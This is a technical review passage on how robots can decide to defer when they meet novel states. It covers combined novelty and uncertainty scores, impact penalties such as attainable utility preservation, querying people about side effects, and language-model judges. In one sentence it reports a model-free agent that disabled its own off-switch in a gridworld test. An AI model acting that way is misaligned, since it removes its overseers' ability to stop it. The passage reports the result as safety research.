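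In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) searched for good combinations among 28 detectors. The best combinations improved on the best single detector by up to 4.5 percentage points, and using more than four detectors brought little or no further benefit. One of their rules was a majority vote in which a tie counts as novel, which with only two scores is the same as the "either" rule.

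The best set of detectors differed from test to test, and finding it required examples of novel pictures or a substitute for them. Novello and colleagues showed that pictures from other collections can be that substitute. For the corridor robot, a useful substitute would have to include both harmless changes and hazards that carry no penalty, and someone would have to label them.

A weighted sum has produced a similar gain in road scenes. *Energy-Aware NECO* (Zhang, Huang and Cao, 2026) scored every pixel of an image by adding a score based on features, weighted 0.6, to one based on the network's outputs, weighted 0.4. The sum ranked 85.4% of pixel pairs correctly, against 82.8% and 81.7% for the two scores alone. However, an ensemble of several networks did better at thresholds that catch nearly every unknown object, which a safety system might need. The test scenes also came from a subset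 chosen to limit extreme weather and lighting, the distractors most likely to cause false alarms on a road.

### "Both" against "either" on robots

No published study appears to have combined a generic score with a true behavioural metric in reinforcement learning. The closest comparison comes from robots trained to imitate demonstrations. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested the "both" and "either" rules on tasks such as stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They varied details such as the size of the blocks and the starting shape of the rope. The robots sometimes succeeded despite these changes, so the tests included some harmless novelty.

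#### The two scores

One score measures how unfamiliar an observation is. It uses two networks, both of which receive features from the robot's own encoder. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on familiar observations. The score is the size of the second network's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations.

The other score measures how uncertain the robot is about what to do. The policy generates many possible sequences of next actions, and the score is their entropy. Variance would be misleading because a robot may have two good ways round an obstacle. Its possible actions would then fall into two tight groups, left and right, with a large variance but a fairly low entropy.

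The system adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It sets the thresholds using only successful attempts, 50 per simulated task and 10 per real-robot task.

#### Results

The table shows averages over five tasks, with two ways of setting the thresholds.

| Threshold | Rule | Failures flagged | Successes wrongly flagged | Average time of correct alarms, as a share of the maximum episode length |
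|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the attempt | Both | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Changes during the attempt | Either | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Constant | Both | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 57% | 20% |

With the changing threshold, the "either" rule flagged nearly everything almost at once, so it was of little use. The "both" rule did much better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag) of 78%, compared with 67% for the novelty score alone and 74% for the uncertainty score alone. Nearly all the improvement over the uncertainty score came from the two real-robot tasks. Römer and colleagues still recommend considering the "either" rule where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items.

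They also prove an upper limit on the false-alarm rate when the robot succeeds in familiar conditions. The limit applies to the constant threshold but not to the changing one, which gave the best balance in the experiments. Neither threshold has a proven limit on false alarms in new surroundings.

These results support the "both" rule for predicting task failures, but not for detecting side effects. A robot that folded the rope correctly but broke a vase on the way would count as a success. The rule could also fail for an agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied rarely hesitated when it met the coin, so its uncertainty would have stayed low and prevented an alarm, even if a novelty score had risen because the coin had moved.

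#### Combining inputs instead of scores

In their benchmark for asking for help, Danesh and colleagues gave a single detector, Deep SVDD, every combination of the raw observation, the novice's internal features and its action probabilities. A detector with all three inputs has more information than a rule that receives only two finished scores, but Deep SVDD still didn't consistently perform best.

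They then investigated what was holding the methods back. Choosing thresholds with full access to the test tasks helped little in most environments, but replacing the methods with help policies trained on the test tasks brought large improvements in 10 of the 19. Danesh and colleagues conclude that simple threshold rules are too restrictive. However, the trained policies also learned from the test tasks which changes mattered, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more flexible rules and how much from that extra information.

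### Graded responses

A robot doesn't have to choose between carrying on as usual and handing over control. It can respond differently to each combination of scores.

| Generic score | Behavioural score | Typical cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Ordinary state, or a harm that was routine in training | Carry on |
| Low | High | Small visible change that affects the reward | Defer |
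| High | High | Large visible change that affects the reward | Defer |
| High | Low | New distractor or new unpriced hazard | Run a cheap check, or avoid irreversible actions |

#### A cheap check

Whether a person or a program carries out the check, it can separate posters from vases only if it uses information that the two scores lack. In the worked example, about 124 of the 1,000 states have a high generic score and a low behavioural one, including 16 of the 20 hazards. If a check on these states correctly classifies 90% of the harmless ones and 90% of the hazards, and the robot defers whenever the check reports a hazard or the behavioural score is high, the robot raises about 64 false alarms and catches between 16 and 17 hazards. With the generic score alone, it raised 117 false alarms and caught 18 hazards.

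Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose each request to a person counts as a loss of 1 unit, each check as 0.1, and each missed hazard as 50. The generic score alone then has a total loss of 235, with 135 from requests and 100 from the two hazards it misses. The graded rule has a total loss of about 264, with about 80 from requests, 12 from checks and 171 from missed hazards. Its total is lower than the generic score's only if a missed hazard counts as less than about 30 units, or if the check is more reliable. With a check that recognised 95% of hazards, the graded rule's total would fall to about 224.

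#### Avoiding irreversible actions

The robot could also keep working but limit itself to actions it can undo. In the corridor, it would avoid the shortcut and take the long way round. If the novelty turned out to be only a poster, the robot would have taken three extra steps without needing anyone's attention.

To follow such a rule, the robot has to identify which actions are irreversible, and the result depends on the distance it uses. After breaking the vase, it can roll back to where it was, and a behavioural metric puts this new state at distance 0 from the one before the crash, so the action appears reversible. A generic distance can register the broken glass, but also a change in the light or a person walking past, which would make harmless trips appear irreversible.

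Labels are one way around this. Danesh and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Xie and colleagues that uses reversibility labels to decide when an agent needs an intervention. An engineer could also write a short list of permitted actions, such as stopping, waiting and retracing the last few steps. Even these can cause harm. During the San Francisco power failure, Waymo's cars added to the congestion while they waited for someone to confirm that they could go.

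## Adding knowledge of what might matter

A new poster and a new vase can produce the same pair of scores because neither score contains information about what people value. That information has to come from elsewhere. Engineers can write additional rewards, the robot can ask people what it may disturb, or a model pretrained on text and images can estimate whether an unfamiliar object matters.

### Distances over several rewards

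A behavioural metric ignores the vase because the delivery reward doesn't depend on it. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives the similar example of an agent that learns a bisimulation representation while opening door A. The representation includes only door A, so the agent can't use it to open door B. Adding a reward for opening door B would bring that door into the representation, and a reward that depends on vases would likewise make the metric sensitive to the vase in the corridor.

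One way to use several rewards is to calculate the bisimulation distance for each of them and keep the largest:

D(s, t) = max over r in R of d_r(s, t)

Here R is the set of rewards, and d_r is the bisimulation metric for reward r. Two states are at distance 0 only if no reward in the set distinguishes them. No published behavioural metric appears to take this form, and the calculations below do not come from a paper. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a similar method to compare state-goal pairs, but its aim is to recognise when two tasks are equivalent.

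Suppose γ = 0.9 and the set contains the delivery reward and a reward of 1 per step while the vase is intact. If the robot waits, the state with an intact vase earns 1 more per step than the state with a broken one. Adding the vase reward therefore raises the distance between the two states from 0 to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. But adding a reward of 1 per step while the old poster is on the wall also puts the states with the old and new posters 10 apart, if the poster in each state stays up.

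The exact wording of a reward matters too. If the robot is rewarded for intact vases, a corridor with a vase on a high shelf is at distance 10 from a corridor with no vase, even though the robot can't reach the shelf. A penalty of 1 per step after a vase breaks works better. The corridor with the high shelf is then at distance 0 from the one with no vase, while a corridor with a vase in the next cell is at distance 0.9 × 10 = 9, because rolling forward would break the vase.

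With the policy-dependent metric, the same penalty is close to the ideal trigger for the corridor. The distance is 9 if the policy is about to steer the robot into the vase and 0 if it takes the robot the long way round. Adding a new poster leaves the distance at 0 as long as the poster doesn't change the robot's route.

This works only because somebody thought of vases. If an engineer included every possible reward between 0 and 1 to avoid having to think of such things, the score would show only whether the robot had been in exactly the same state before. For any two different states, the set would contain a reward that is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If waiting leaves both states unchanged, they would be 10 apart, the largest distance such rewards allow, so a speck of dust would count as much as an open stairwell.

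The score's ability to catch side effects therefore depends on which rewards the engineer includes. Writing a penalty for breaking vases for use in the distance is still easier than adding it to the training reward, because the engineer only has to decide that a broken vase justifies asking a question, not how many late parcels would be equally bad. A learned encoder would also need training examples of broken vases, or some other way to recognise them.

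### Preserving the ability to do other things

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses extra rewards in a different way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it as a penalty for actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent would receive if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that reward. Both sums run over all the auxiliary rewards.

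Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 per step while the vase is intact, and the robot is in the cell just before the vase. The robot can still earn 10 if it waits, but if it rolls forward it earns 1 for the current step and nothing afterwards. The penalty is λ × 9/10, or about 0.6 with the paper's default λ of 0.67. The shortcut raises the discounted value of the delivery by only 0.16, from 0.43 to 0.59, so the robot takes the long way.

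An auxiliary reward for the old poster adds no penalty, because the new poster stays on the wall whether the robot moves or waits. A novelty score reacts to anything new because it compares the present with the past. AUP instead compares what would happen if the robot moved with what would happen if it waited, starting from the same state, which cancels out changes the robot has no part in.

An engineer could turn this penalty into a deference rule by having the robot ask for help whenever the penalty for its next action exceeds a threshold. The baseline for comparison can be something other than doing nothing. For example, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

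#### Random rewards

The auxiliary rewards don't have to be about vases. Turner and colleagues used reward functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five of these functions were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

A rough calculation suggests why so few random rewards can work. Before the crash, the robot can reach states where the vase is intact and states where it is broken. Afterwards it can reach only the broken ones. If there are equally many of each, a random reward has its highest value in one of the lost, intact-vase states half of the time. The chance that none of five random rewards does is then 1 in 32.

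The penalty must also not stop the agent from doing its task. In these small grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary total to zero, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ. The reward for finishing was 1, so the agent never went to the goal when λ was above 1.

#### What to compare with

The agent's actions are compared with a baseline course of events, and the choice of baseline creates its own problems. The table gives examples from Turner and colleagues and from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

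| Baseline | Example of what goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent stops a pallet that was already moving towards a person |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to be destroyed |
| What would happen if the agent did nothing from now on | The agent opens a door to leave and doesn't close it, and the wind knocks over a vase |

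In the door example, the agent receives a penalty for the future breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so closing the door brings no benefit. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer to compare with never having acted, while Turner and colleagues prefer to make a new comparison at each step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline, with values that the agent estimates in imagined situations.

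The stepwise version of AUP avoided the side effect in all five of the 2019 gridworlds, including one where the agent could disable its own off-switch. But that version planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. A version without a model disabled the switch, because the effects of doing so appeared too late for a one-step comparison to detect.

#### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. An agent moves through a grid of cells that grow and die by fixed rules. It earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and a hidden score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns.

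The researchers did not tell the agent that green cells mattered. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and they used the images it collected to train an encoder that compresses each image to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how its actions affected this reward, and 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty.

The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, trained without a penalty.

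| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are large reductions for a penalty based on one arbitrary number, but they were uneven. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, instead of 28%. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised the researchers. A strong enough penalty stopped the agent from moving.

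An agent with a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, avoided more side effects than AUP in two of the tasks but consistently earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned none. It was penalised for changes it had not caused, and a pixel-based novelty score has the same weakness of counting such changes.

The main comparison tested agents on the same eight levels they had trained on. AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO in further runs where each episode used a new level. However, those levels rearranged familiar kinds of cell and contained no new kinds of object.

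### Rewarding possible future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. Their method adds a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. Vᵢ(s) is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to reach the target, and 0 if it can't get there. With γ = 0.9, Vᵢ(s) is 0.59 for a target five steps away. Once the vase is broken, Vᵢ(s) is 0 for any target with an intact vase.

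This reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. Many future tasks require the sushi to exist, so the agent takes it off the belt.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then pursue the same future task, and the real one earns the reward only when both have reached the target. If outcomes are certain, Vᵢ becomes γ to the power of the larger of the two agents' step counts. Once the person has eaten the sushi in the idle agent's world, that agent can't reach any state where the sushi is uneaten, so the real agent no longer earns anything for saving it.

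The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the box puzzles, the agent must collect coins without pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Single box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
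| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start fails when the task is irreversible. Once the agent collects a coin, it can't return to the start, so trapping a box doesn't lower the reward any further. The future-tasks reward still counts each box separately. But calculating it exactly ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle, and the neural network used instead failed to prevent about a third of the side effects.

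### What impact penalties miss

AUP and the future-tasks method can distinguish a poster from a vase without a list of valuable objects, but they measure lost options rather than harm. They would therefore penalise breaking an heirloom vase as much as breaking an identical one that somebody has thrown out.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both methods also protect only what the agent itself will be able to do. They can therefore miss effects on others, since a robot that wakes a sleeping patient may lose none of its own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes the same restriction and considers what other agents will still be able to do, which requires some knowledge of who they are and what they can do.

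The biggest difficulty for deference is that the values have to be right in an unfamiliar state. AUP penalises rolling into the vase only if the robot can predict that the vase will break and stay broken. A robot that has never seen a vase may treat it like a cardboard box, or its encoder may not represent it at all. Posters do not affect the exact penalty, but a learned estimate of Qᵢ can change unpredictably when the robot sees a new one.

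Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary values with any available scores and strengthen the penalty after each observed harm. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target, but the adjustment comes too late to prevent the first irreversible mistake.

### Asking people what the robot may change

People can tell a robot things that no score can calculate, such as whether a particular vase is an heirloom, but they would not put up with questions about every object in a building. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a method for choosing a few useful questions.

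In one approach, a state is a list of features, such as the robot's position, the condition of a carpet and whether a door is open. The robot may change some features freely and must never change others. If it is unknown whether the robot may change a feature, the robot treats that feature as forbidden until a person gives permission.

#### Which features are relevant

The robot doesn't need to ask about most unknown features, because it would have no reason to change them. The method finds the relevant ones by planning under different assumptions.

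1. Assume the robot may change every unknown feature, and find the best plan. If that plan breaks the vase, the vase is relevant.
2. Forbid changes to the vase and plan again. If the new plan crosses a rug and dirties it, the rug is relevant too.
3. Repeat with other combinations of forbidden features until no new feature appears.

The poster never appears on the list, because no plan changes it. The vase appears only when breaking it would save time. If the robot's best route is the long way round, it asks about neither object. This is very close to the ideal behaviour in the corridor, and it depends on what the robot would do rather than on how new anything looks.

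#### Which question to ask

If the robot can ask only a limited number of questions, it chooses those with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of a question is how much worse the robot does than if it had asked the best alternative.

Suppose the shortcut past the vase takes five steps, a route over the rug takes six and the long way takes eight. The robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the rug and only the vase is expendable, it takes eight steps when it could have taken five, a regret of three. If it asks about the vase and only the rug is expendable, it takes eight steps instead of six, a regret of two. The robot asks about the vase because the largest possible regret is smaller.

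Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method on 1,500 randomly generated 6 × 6 grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. The method always found the question with the smallest worst-case regret, and took much less time than checking every possible question. A greedy method built up its question one plan at a time, adding all the unknown features that each plan would change. It chose worse questions when the robot could ask about several features and many were relevant.

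In these tests a safe route always existed, so a poor question only wasted time. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, covers robots that have no plan they know to be safe. These robots try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

#### What people and feature lists leave out

The method requires a complete model of the environment and a list of its features. If the list doesn't include the vase, the robot can't ask about it and will plan a path straight through it. A robot that relies on a camera needs an encoder to turn the vase into a feature, which again raises the problem that the encoder may discard it.

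People also make mistakes. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that a person may leave out a restriction because the outcome it would forbid seems impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. Someone who lets the robot move a box may not know what is inside it, and the person answering may not own the vase.

Another approach is to learn from corrections. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes how Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a penalty for side effects from feedback, then let the agent reduce side effects only within a fixed limit on lost task performance. A penalty learned this way could apply to many later vases, but a correction given after the first vase breaks can't save that vase.

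### Pretrained models as judges

A language model has been trained on text about vases, gas leaks and sleeping cats, even if the robot has never encountered any of them. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used this knowledge to find unusual combinations of ordinary objects. In one example, a truck was carrying traffic lights that were switched off, and a driving system detected a stream of traffic lights passing through its own car.

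The two-stage monitor of Sinha and colleagues runs a language model only when a fast novelty score flags something. They tested it on a drone that had to land on a red box. When a keyboard, an object new to the drone, appeared on the ground, the novelty score raised an alarm. The language model correctly classified the keyboard as unimportant, and the drone landed. When another drone was already on the box, the model sent the landing drone elsewhere. A generic novelty score alone would have triggered a call for help both times.

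#### Error rates

Sinha and colleagues also measured how well several models judged unusual scenes for an air taxi. The scenes were short text descriptions, some with harmless oddities and others with real dangers, and the model had to decide whether to continue.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) have a large model do most of the reasoning in advance. It lists about ten general ways things could go wrong, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". During operation, a smaller model turns each description of the surroundings into a list of numbers and measures how close that description is to each danger. The robot treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all descriptions from safe operation. A walking robot in a room under construction could then treat a ladder as safe but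 avoid a person standing on one.

| Test | Judge | Dangers recognised | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air taxi | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% |
| Air taxi | GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 82% | 28% |
| Air taxi | GPT-4, answering at once | 65% | 6% |
| Air taxi | GPT-4, reasoning first | 89% | 10% |
| Walking robot | GPT-4o | 89% | 60% |
| Walking robot | o3-mini | 95% | 20% |
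| Walking robot | o4-mini | 100% | 30% |
| Walking robot | Ten dangers listed in advance | 82% | 2% |

GPT-4 with reasoning has almost the same error rates in the air-taxi test as the check in the earlier worked example. Given the harm assumed for each kind of error in that example, the hazards the check missed outweighed the false alarms it prevented.

The last row shows the result for the best of three small models on the walking robot. The other two recognised only 51% and 59% of the dangers in that test, although one of them was the best on a set of driving scenes. An engineer choosing a model before seeing any dangers might have picked a much worse one.

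All the large models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but published error rates for newer models on this question are hard to find. Both tests also mainly covered dangers to the robot's operation or to people, so they give little evidence about harm to belongings.

#### Delays

The judge's answer may arrive too late. In Sinha and colleagues' hardware tests, the object detector and the fast novelty score together took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason about a scene, and GPT-4 took 18.9. Their simulated drone averaged 2.5 metres per second, so it would travel about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time needed for a diagnosis can cause the collision that the diagnosis should prevent.

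Sinha and colleagues planned for this delay by having the drone always keep several escape routes open, all beginning with the same few movements. When the novelty score rises, the drone makes these shared movements, which slow it down, until the model responds. In 500 simulated scenarios with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing place the model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

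Delays have since become shorter. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a judge that can check a driving system's plans more than ten times a second, even over a network connection. The judge checks whether the planned path matches the system's stated reasoning, not whether an unfamiliar object matters. Speed is less important for the corridor robot, because it can usually stop and wait.

A slower model isn't always better. In *SlowFastVAD* (2025), which looks for unusual events in surveillance video, the fast detector processed 1,655 frames a second and the slow model one every two seconds, yet the slow model did worse on one of three collections. One response is to combine the two scores, as *ReactVAU* (2026) does, also for video. It adds them with fixed weights and confirms an alarm only if the total is high enough. In a corridor, however, a large enough novelty score could confirm an alarm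 about a poster even after the slow model had dismissed it.

#### What the judge doesn't receive

A judge can be wrong because its input is wrong. Sinha and colleagues used an object detector to turn camera images into text, and in simulated street scenes it sometimes described real stop signs as pictures of stop signs. The reverse error could affect the corridor robot. If the description of a film poster mentions a fire but not that it is a picture, the judge could raise a false alarm even though its response fits the text it was given.

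General knowledge also doesn't include private facts. A pretrained model can recognise that vases are often valuable and that objects beside a bin are often rubbish, but not that a particular vase belonged to somebody's grandmother.

The two-stage design is also limited because the judge examines only what the novelty score flags. If a vase on the floor gets a low novelty score because the robot trained among vases on shelves, the robot breaks it without consulting the judge. Checking a few unflagged states at regular intervals would catch some of these cases, but it would require more computation and lead to more false alarms from the judge itself.
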